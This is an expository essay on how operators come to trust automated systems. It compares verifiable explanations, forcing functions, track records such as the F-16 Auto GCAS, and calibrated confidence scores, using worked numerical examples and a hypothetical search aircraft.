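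The researchers expected the highlighted path to help in the medium mazes too, but it made no clear difference there. This result is consistent with the theory if people found those mazes easy enough to solve by eye, but that explanation is fitted to the result afterwards. To test the theory properly, researchers would need to measure the effort of solving and checking first, and then predict where explanations will help.

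The mazes were also unusually favorable to explanations because the explanation for a wrong answer always contained a visible flaw, such as a step through a wall. When the search aircraft mistook a buoy for a raft, its reasoning had no such flaw, because each step followed correctly from an outdated chart.

If the theory is right, better machines will get less checking. In the model above, checking beats accepting unchecked only if

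*v* < *p*(*A* − *s*)

In the large maze, this limit is 1 point of effort when the machine is wrong 20% of the time and 0.1 when it is wrong 2% of the time. Checking a highlighted path takes 0.6 points of effort, so it is worthwhile in the first case but not in the second. If a wrong answer lost 100 points instead of 10, the limit for the more reliable machine would be 1.9, and checking would be worthwhile again. An explanation that works well in an experiment with frequent errors may therefore go unread in a control room where errors are rare, unless the operator keeps in mind how serious an error would be.

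### Explanations that let people verify the answer

Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, apply a similar idea to the whole literature. They argue that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it lets the person verify the answer, and that most explanations don't. For example, highlighting the words that made a machine call a review fake shows what influenced the machine, but the reader still can't tell whether the review is fake. But if a factual question is answered with a quotation from a trusted encyclopedia that contains the answer, the reader can verify it.

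They sorted 29 published results. In 21, the explanation didn't let the person verify the machine's advice, and the team failed to beat both the person alone and the machine alone. In five, the explanation did allow verification and the team beat both. In the other three, the team beat both without a verifiable explanation, but it also did so when the person saw only the machine's advice and confidence, so the explanation may have contributed nothing.

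The split is perhaps too clean. Fok and Weld already knew how each experiment had turned out when they decided which explanations allowed verification. One of their five successes, a quiz game, is also doubtful, because the paper by Bansal and colleagues, which Fok and Weld both worked on, lists the same experiment among those in which the team did not beat the machine. The remaining cases still support the theory, but someone who hasn't seen the results should sort the explanations again.

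Fok and Weld also conclude that faithfulness is largely irrelevant to this kind of decision. A highlighted path out of a maze proves that the exit is reachable, even if the machine guessed the exit and drew the path afterwards. Similarly, a sharp close-up of a life raft justifies the detour however the detector arrived at 0.62. Faithfulness does matter to an engineer who wants to know whether the detector will work in choppy water, because that depends on what the detector actually responds to.

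Some answers are easier to verify than others. The operator can confirm that the aircraft's route avoids a squall by comparing it with a current weather map. Confirming that no better route exists is much harder, because the operator would have to rule out every other route. If a path goes through a wall, the machine's argument is bad, but the exit it chose could still be the right one. One of the most common tasks in these experiments is forecasting whether a defendant will commit another crime, and no explanation can let the operator verify that forecast, because the outcome doesn't exist yet.

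### Air traffic controllers and crewless ships

Few of these experiments involved professionals doing their own job. Hurter, Degas and colleagues (2024), in *Examining Decision-Making in Air Traffic Control*, tested 11 experts, mostly instructors, and 10 students near the end of their training. An algorithm proposed ways to keep aircraft apart, and each participant saw its proposals in three forms. The plain display showed the new paths, the instructions to give and the smallest distance between the aircraft. A heat map added green and red areas showing which other paths the algorithm had found safe or dangerous. A storyboard presented the solution step by step, with an alternative and the latest moment the controller could act. After studying a proposal for up to a minute, participants drew their own solution.

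Participants understood the plain version better than the storyboard, and their trust didn't differ significantly between the three versions. All 11 experts preferred the plain version, as did six of the ten students. The experts said it was straightforward and let them decide faster. Some worried that the heat map would cover important information on the radar.

The extra material apparently didn't even make the algorithm's reasons clearer. Participants rated the statement "I understand why the proposed solution has been generated" from 1 to 5. For easy conflicts the averages were 4.33 for the plain display, 4.33 for the heat map and 4.22 for the storyboard, and for hard conflicts all three were 3.44. (The decimals suggest that these figures come from nine people rather than all 21.)

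This result fits the checking account fairly well, even though it seems to count against explanation. The plain display already showed the paths and the smallest separation, which a controller needs to judge whether a solution is safe. The other two displays explained how the algorithm had searched, but they took more reading. The published design doesn't include deliberately faulty proposals, so the test can't show which display would best help controllers catch one. The participants also had little training with the new displays. Several thought the fuller explanations would be useful in the classroom, where controllers aren't under time pressure.

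Time pressure is also a concern for people who supervise ships from shore. *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares, 2025) covers 100 studies of autonomous ships. It found that the risk of unsafe actions by operators is concentrated in emergencies and in handovers between machine and human control, when an operator has the least time to read a long explanation. The review proposes estimating the operator's mental state as she works and adjusting what the system explains and when.

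It also recommends displays that connect a ship's maneuver to the collision rule behind it. Such explanations are promising because operators know the rules. If the display states that the ship is giving way to a vessel crossing from starboard, the operator can look for that vessel. She can't check a list of the factors that a neural network weighed most heavily in the same way. The adaptive system as a whole is still a proposal, and a wrong estimate of the operator's workload could cause it to hide an explanation when she needs it.

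### Making people think first

Fok and Weld cite several studies in which people who saw an explanation before forming their own view became anchored to the machine's answer. An obvious remedy is to make people think first, for instance by asking for their own answer or making them wait before the explanation appears. Researchers call these techniques cognitive forcing functions.

Vasconcelos and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Buçinca and others in which forcing functions made people less likely to accept wrong advice, but also less likely to accept correct advice. People also performed best with the designs they liked and trusted least.

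An example shows how the price can exceed the benefit. Suppose a machine gives 80 right recommendations and 20 wrong ones, and a compulsory pause has these effects:

| | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | *d′* |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pause | 90% | 60% | 1.03 |
| Compulsory pause | 82% | 45% | 1.04 |

The operator accepts three fewer wrong recommendations but rejects between six and seven more right ones. Her ability to tell them apart (*d′*) has hardly changed, so the pause has only made her more reluctant to accept recommendations. That is worthwhile if accepting a wrong recommendation is more than about twice as bad as rejecting a right one. It is not worthwhile for the aircraft looking for survivors, where ignoring a real raft is the worse mistake.

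A pause also takes time that an operator approving a collision-avoidance maneuver doesn't have. Thinking first also doesn't make people stick to a good answer. Some of the student controllers began to doubt their own solutions when the algorithm proposed something different.

Another remedy is to present the case against the recommendation as well as the case for it. Bansal and colleagues tried this by highlighting the words that supported the machine's second choice along with those that supported its first. In a pilot study, this made people less likely to accept the machine's mistakes, but it also helped them less when the machine was right. In the main experiment, explaining both choices led to about the same accuracy as explaining only the first.

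They then tried to combine the benefits of both approaches by arguing for the second choice only when the machine was unsure. In each set of 50 reviews, they did this for the 25 on which its confidence was lowest, which included seven of its eight mistakes. People agreed with the machine less often on these reviews, as the researchers had hoped, but their accuracy didn't significantly improve. The machine was still right on 18 of the 25, so being more suspicious of all of them didn't help. People had to work out which seven answers were wrong, and the arguments on both sides apparently weren't enough for that. The method also gave people no warning about the eighth mistake, which was among the confident answers.

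A more drastic remedy is to stop asking people to judge complete recommendations. In over 95% of the systems in the 2024 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, the person made the final decision after receiving the machine's input. Only three of the 106 experiments assigned some parts of the task to the person and others to the machine in advance. Those teams did slightly better on average than either partner alone, but with so few experiments this could easily be chance. *AutoAnalysis* has since found that dividing the work is associated with better results relative to both people alone and the better partner, although this finding is as exploratory as the one about explanations.

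The search aircraft could fly to any contact above an agreed threshold and take a close-up image without asking its operator to approve the estimate of 0.62. She would then decide whether the image shows a raft, which she can see for herself. This uses fuel on every false contact, and it works only when a closer look takes few resources and does no harm.

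## Track record and stated confidence instead of reasons

If the search aircraft can inspect contacts without asking, its operator has to decide in advance how much freedom to give it, rather than judge each detour. Its past results may be more useful for that decision than its reasoning.

### The case against needing reasons

People can trust a track record without an explanation, a point Yann LeCun made in a remark about the interpretability of a taxi driver. Passengers rely on the driver's license and record, and on the fact that most taxi rides end well, without asking how the driver recognizes a red light. Doctors likewise prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, because they could see that it was effective.

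A track record also avoids some of the problems with explanations. It takes seconds to read, and because it is only a count of successes and failures, it can't be unfaithful in the way a machine's account of its reasons can. In the pooled experiments, adding an explanation to a machine's advice improved people's decisions by less than a tenth of a standard deviation.

Requiring a machine to give reasons may even make it perform worse. Zacharias and colleagues attribute this concern to the AI researcher Peter Norvig, who was thinking of the success of statistical models of language. Suppose an opaque detector finds 95 of 100 life rafts and a detector with readable rules finds 90. The readable detector is the better choice only if its reasons help the operator find more than five of the ten rafts it misses.

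Finally, some machines have to act before anyone could ask them a question.

### Taking over at the last moment

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) on the F-16 fighter compares the aircraft's projected path with a digital map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent, it takes control, levels the wings, pulls up at five times the force of gravity and returns control to the pilot. According to AFRL, the US Air Force laboratory that developed the system with Lockheed Martin, crashes into the ground cause about half of F-16 losses and 75% of pilot deaths.

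The Air Force began fitting the system in September 2014, and Air Force Magazine reports that it saved two pilots within four months. In *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor*, Thuloweit describes a trainee who lost consciousness under high acceleration before the system pulled his aircraft up. No explanation could have helped him decide whether to let the system take over. Lockheed Martin credits the system with saving at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s, according to JNS's *Lockheed Martin to equip Israeli F-16s with anti-crash system*.

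Earlier systems only warned the pilot. They gave false alarms and couldn't help anyone who was unconscious or disoriented. But an automatic pull-up that comes too early interrupts the mission, and pilots can switch the system off. *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho et al., 2015) describes how the developers dealt with this. They had pilots fly toward terrain and pull up when they were no longer comfortable. If pilots would pull up four seconds before impact and the aircraft needs at least two and a half seconds to clear the ground, the system has a second and a half to act without annoying anyone. The developers call this the nuisance budget. They also ranked avoiding a collision third among the system's goals, after doing no harm and not interfering with the mission.

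### What built pilots' trust

Lyons and colleagues interviewed 15 test pilots about the system. The pilots cared most about the absence of false alarms. They had also seen it work reliably, and they liked that it pulled up much as they would have, which is a simple form of cognitive congruence. The display also helped. Two arrows, called chevrons, move toward each other as the aircraft approaches the point where the system will act. They don't show why it will act, but the pilot doesn't need to be told because the system has only one reason to act.

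Test pilots know a system far better than most of its users will. Lyons (2021), in *Trust Research in AFRL*, summarizes a study that followed ordinary F-16 pilots over three years:

| Year | Survey answers | Interviews | Trust | Pilots who had experienced an activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 142 | 168 | Highly variable, moderate at best | About 10% |
| 2 | 100 | 131 | Moderate to high | About 20% |
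| 3 | 77 | 103 | Very high and universal | About 34% |

Several things changed at once during those years, so nobody can say exactly how much each one raised trust, but the results rule out some simple explanations. The chevrons alone can't have been enough, because pilots already liked them in the first year, when trust was moderate at best. Personal experience of an activation can't account for most of the trust either. In the third year trust was very high, even though about two-thirds of the pilots had never experienced one.

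Lyons gives much of the credit to saves that pilots heard about. A video of a student's save was the tipping point in the second year, and a later save of a student and an instructor "sealed the deal". But pilots also knew little about how the system worked in the first year. By the third, it was part of their training, and many had practiced with a related function that lets the pilot trigger the recovery. The study can't separate the effect of the saves from that of this knowledge.

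The best evidence that understanding mattered comes from the system's mistakes. A pilot who knows why a system misbehaves can keep trusting it in other situations. Early errors made pilots uncertain, and Lyons notes that technical information and pilots' beliefs about the cause mattered at that stage. In the second year, pilots became concerned about a new kind of nuisance, but their trust kept rising. By the third year, they understood the problem, could predict it and had some control over it, and a fix was on the way.

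In a survey of 142 F-16 pilots, *Examination of Factors Related to Pilot Acceptance Behaviors* (2019) found that pilots who considered the system useful were also much more likely to use it. Because this was a single survey, using the system may have led them to consider it useful.

None of this shows that pilots' trust was calibrated. The number of survey answers fell by almost half, and the pilots who stopped answering may have been those who disliked the system. A pilot who hears only about saves doesn't learn how often the system fails. Lyons and colleagues also worried that the chevrons might encourage pilots to fly closer to the ground by showing them how much room is left.

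### Where a track record runs out

Auto GCAS is unusually well suited to being judged by its track record because it does one job, its designers fixed its priorities in advance, and pilots can recognize its successes. An autonomous system that chooses its own goals in unfamiliar places has few of these advantages.

A machine's track record applies to the conditions in which it has operated. A ground-avoidance system tuned for fighters could be a constant nuisance on a small civil airplane, which approaches the ground at every landing. In *Certifiable Trust in Autonomous Systems*, Lyons, Clark and colleagues (2017) explain that engineers can't test every combination of failures in advance, so they test software components separately, and regulators rely on a human pilot to handle whatever remains. The pilot is therefore most needed in situations for which the machine has no record. Lyons and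 colleagues propose adding transparency about the machine's goals and limits and training people with it in varied scenarios, but they don't test this proposal.

Rare failures are another gap. If a machine completes *n* missions without a serious failure, its failure rate *f* could still be as high as the value that solves

(1 − *f*)ⁿ = 0.05

which is roughly 3/*n*. (A higher rate would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time.) So 300 perfect missions are compatible with a failure in every hundred. To show that failures are rarer than one in 100,000, the machine would need about 300,000 perfect missions, all with the same software. An operator who can see that the aircraft is using an outdated chart doesn't have to wait for those statistics.

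A record also measures only the outcomes that someone chose to count. A taxi driver who always arrives on time may do it by speeding. A search aircraft with an excellent record of finding rafts may find them by using up fuel the coordinator wanted to save, and she will notice this only if she can see how the aircraft ranks its goals.

Last, people need reasons in order to correct a machine. Scientific American describes how Pomerleau, who built an early neural network for driving, had to test its responses extensively in the lab to work out why it had gone wrong, because the network had not stored what it had learned in readable form. Today's robotaxis pose the same difficulty. Tomov (2026), an engineer at the robotaxi developer Motional, gives the example of a car that brakes to a halt on a clear road. A passenger can't tell whether it has detected a hazard or malfunctioned. A good safety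 record might satisfy her, but an engineer needs to know why the car stopped in order to fix it.

### What a confidence of 0.8 should mean

A track record gives the operator one figure for all cases, while a confidence score applies to the case in front of her. The scores are calibrated if, for every value *q*,

P(machine is right | stated confidence is *q*) = *q*

Of all the answers to which the machine gives a confidence of 0.8, then, 80% should be right. Engineers check this by sorting past answers into groups with similar scores. A common summary is

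calibration error = Σ (share of all answers in the group) × |average confidence − share right|

where Σ means adding up the results for all groups. Suppose the raft detector classifies 1,000 contacts as rafts or other objects, first in the conditions its engineers tested and then in water full of debris from a storm:

| Stated confidence | Contacts | Right in tested conditions | Right among storm debris |
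|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 200 | 122 (61%) | 100 (50%) |
| 0.80 | 300 | 237 (79%) | 180 (60%) |
| 0.95 | 500 | 475 (95%) | 375 (75%) |

In the tested conditions the error is 0.2 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.01 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.005, which is excellent. Among the debris it is 0.2 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.18. The scores look the same as before because the detector responds to warm shapes of a certain size, which the debris also has, so nothing on the display would alert the operator.

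If accepting a wrong answer is three times as bad as rejecting a right one, she should accept answers with less than a 25% chance of being wrong. A score of 0.80 meets that threshold in the familiar conditions. Among the debris, the same score comes with a 40% chance of error, so she should reject the answer or check the image.

Engineers can correct the scores by relabeling 0.80 as 0.60, but only once they know the outcomes of enough new cases. With 50 contacts scored 0.80, the share that the system got right has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points, and the debris may have drifted away by the time they have collected that many.

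Confidence scores can be calibrated and still be nearly useless. The detector from the earlier example is right 95% of the time in clear air and 60% in haze. If it gave every answer a confidence of 0.775, it would have no calibration error over a year split equally between clear and hazy days, but its scores would be too low on every clear day and too high on every hazy one. The operator also needs scores that help distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

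### Judging its own competence for a mission

Before sending the aircraft out, a coordinator may want to know how well it will do on this particular mission. If the aircraft finds 95% of rafts in clear air and 60% in haze, and the forecast is haze over 30% of the search area, its chance of finding a raft that could be anywhere in the area is

0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.60 = 0.845

With haze everywhere, the chance is 60%, and the coordinator might prefer to send a crew.

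Suppose the forecast also includes fog over 20% of the area, leaving 50% clear, and nobody has tested the detector in fog. The tested parts contribute 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.60 = 0.655. The foggy part could add anything from 0 to 0.2. The aircraft should therefore report a range of 66% to 86% and name the fog as the reason, because an operator who saw only a single number couldn't tell that part of it was a guess.

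Conditions also change during a mission, which is one reason Zacharias and colleagues want machines to be aware of their own state and surroundings. Without that awareness, they warn, a machine may overstate its confidence in solutions outside its "operating envelope", the range of conditions it was built for. *Certifiable Trust in Autonomous Systems* describes one way for a machine to monitor itself. Designers write limits on the machine's behavior into its software. As the machine runs, it compares its behavior with these limits, adjusts to stay within them, and reports the result to the operator.

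Such monitoring works best for problems that designers have thought of. The aircraft that mistook a buoy for a raft had a working camera, good visibility and plenty of fuel, so the monitoring would have rated it fully competent. A rule about the age of its charts would have caught the problem, but only if someone had thought to write one. Estimates of mission success also take a long time to check, because each mission gives only one result. After 50 missions with an estimated success rate of 85%, the margin of error on the observed rate is still about 10 percentage points.

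### Confidence scores, feedback and explanations compared

The best-known comparison of confidence scores with explanations is *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020). In the study, 72 people used census data to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants made their own prediction, then chose between it and the machine's. Half saw the machine's confidence, in the form "correct N times out of 10 on individuals similar to this one". The researchers had checked that these scores were well calibrated.

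People shown the confidence scores chose the machine's answer more often when its confidence was above 80%, but there was little difference below that. Without the scores, people relied on the machine about equally at every level of confidence. Everyone learned after each of the 20 practice cases and 40 real ones whether they and the machine had been right, but this feedback alone did not teach people which answers to trust.

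But the scores did not make people's final answers more accurate. On average, participants were right 65% of the time and the machine 75%, and the machine was more accurate than they were at every level of confidence. A low score gave people a reason to doubt the machine, but the cases that were hard for the machine were also hard for them, so they had no better answer to give. The scores might be more useful to an operator who has other information, such as a close-up image or a newer chart.

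Zhang and colleagues then showed nine more people a chart of how much each fact, such as age or occupation, had contributed to the machine's prediction. Such a chart can in principle show that a prediction is uncertain, because the contributions for and against it nearly balance. But these participants relied on the machine no more selectively than people who saw neither a chart nor a score. This is weak evidence that explanations don't help, because each group had only nine people. The earlier experiment by Bansal and colleagues, which found no significant gain from adding explanations to confidence scores, was far larger.

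Giving people a track record doesn't ensure that they use it. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants answered questions, then saw an AI system's answer, then an explanation. They knew that the system had been right about 76% of the time. Seeing its answers raised their accuracy substantially, but only to 49.8%. If the system did as well on these questions as it had before, accepting all its answers would have raised their accuracy by about another 26 percentage points. After they saw the explanations, their accuracy was 48.8%, although they felt more confident.

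Confidence in their own first answers made participants less likely to switch to a conflicting recommendation. Each additional point of confidence cut the odds of switching by about 42%, so someone who would switch half the time at one level would switch 37% of the time at the next. Sticking with a confident answer is sensible for people who know when they are right, but these participants were wrong about half the time even with help. The reported statistics imply only about 27 participants, so the exact figures are uncertain.

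*Effects of Human-Machine Interface Recommendation Accuracy on Trust* (Scielzo and Lin, 2025) tested the effect of misleading confidence scores in a more realistic setting. Twenty-eight people, half of them experienced military pilots, directed four uncrewed aircraft from an F-16 simulator. In each mission, they had to decide which of five possible targets were decoys. A tablet showed a confidence score based on the aircraft's combined sensor data, and a score above 80% was a recommendation to attack. Participants could also check the score against each aircraft's own data, but this option was always available, so the study can't show whether it helped.

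Participants trusted the system more in missions where the scores were accurate throughout or at the start than in the others (3.82 against 2.37 on a five-point scale). They also followed its recommendations more often and identified targets more accurately. Trust didn't change significantly when the scores became better or worse partway through a mission, so Scielzo and Lin conclude that early accuracy anchors trust. If so, an operator whose aircraft flies from clear air into haze might keep trusting scores that have become less accurate. But the evidence for anchoring is weak. By the paper's account, the mission that started well had three accurate scores and the one that started badly had two, so the order wasn't the only difference. The paper's text and table also differ on which scores were accurate in two of the four missions.

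An operator of several aircraft has to track each one's reliability separately. PsyPost's *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms* describes an experiment in which one drone in a group was unreliable. The fighter pilots who took part did not lose trust in the other drones, although the unreliable drone increased the pilots' workload. Lyons, who worked on the study, told PsyPost that the result needs replication.

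In Scielzo and Lin's missions, participants learned whether they had been right both when they attacked a target and when they dismissed a decoy. The search aircraft's operator gets much less feedback. If the aircraft flies to a contact and finds a buoy, she learns about the false alarm, but if it ignores a raft, she may never find out. She could learn how far to trust the aircraft when it investigates a contact, yet still trust it far too much when it ignores one. To prevent this, she could have it inspect a random sample of the contacts it would normally ignore.
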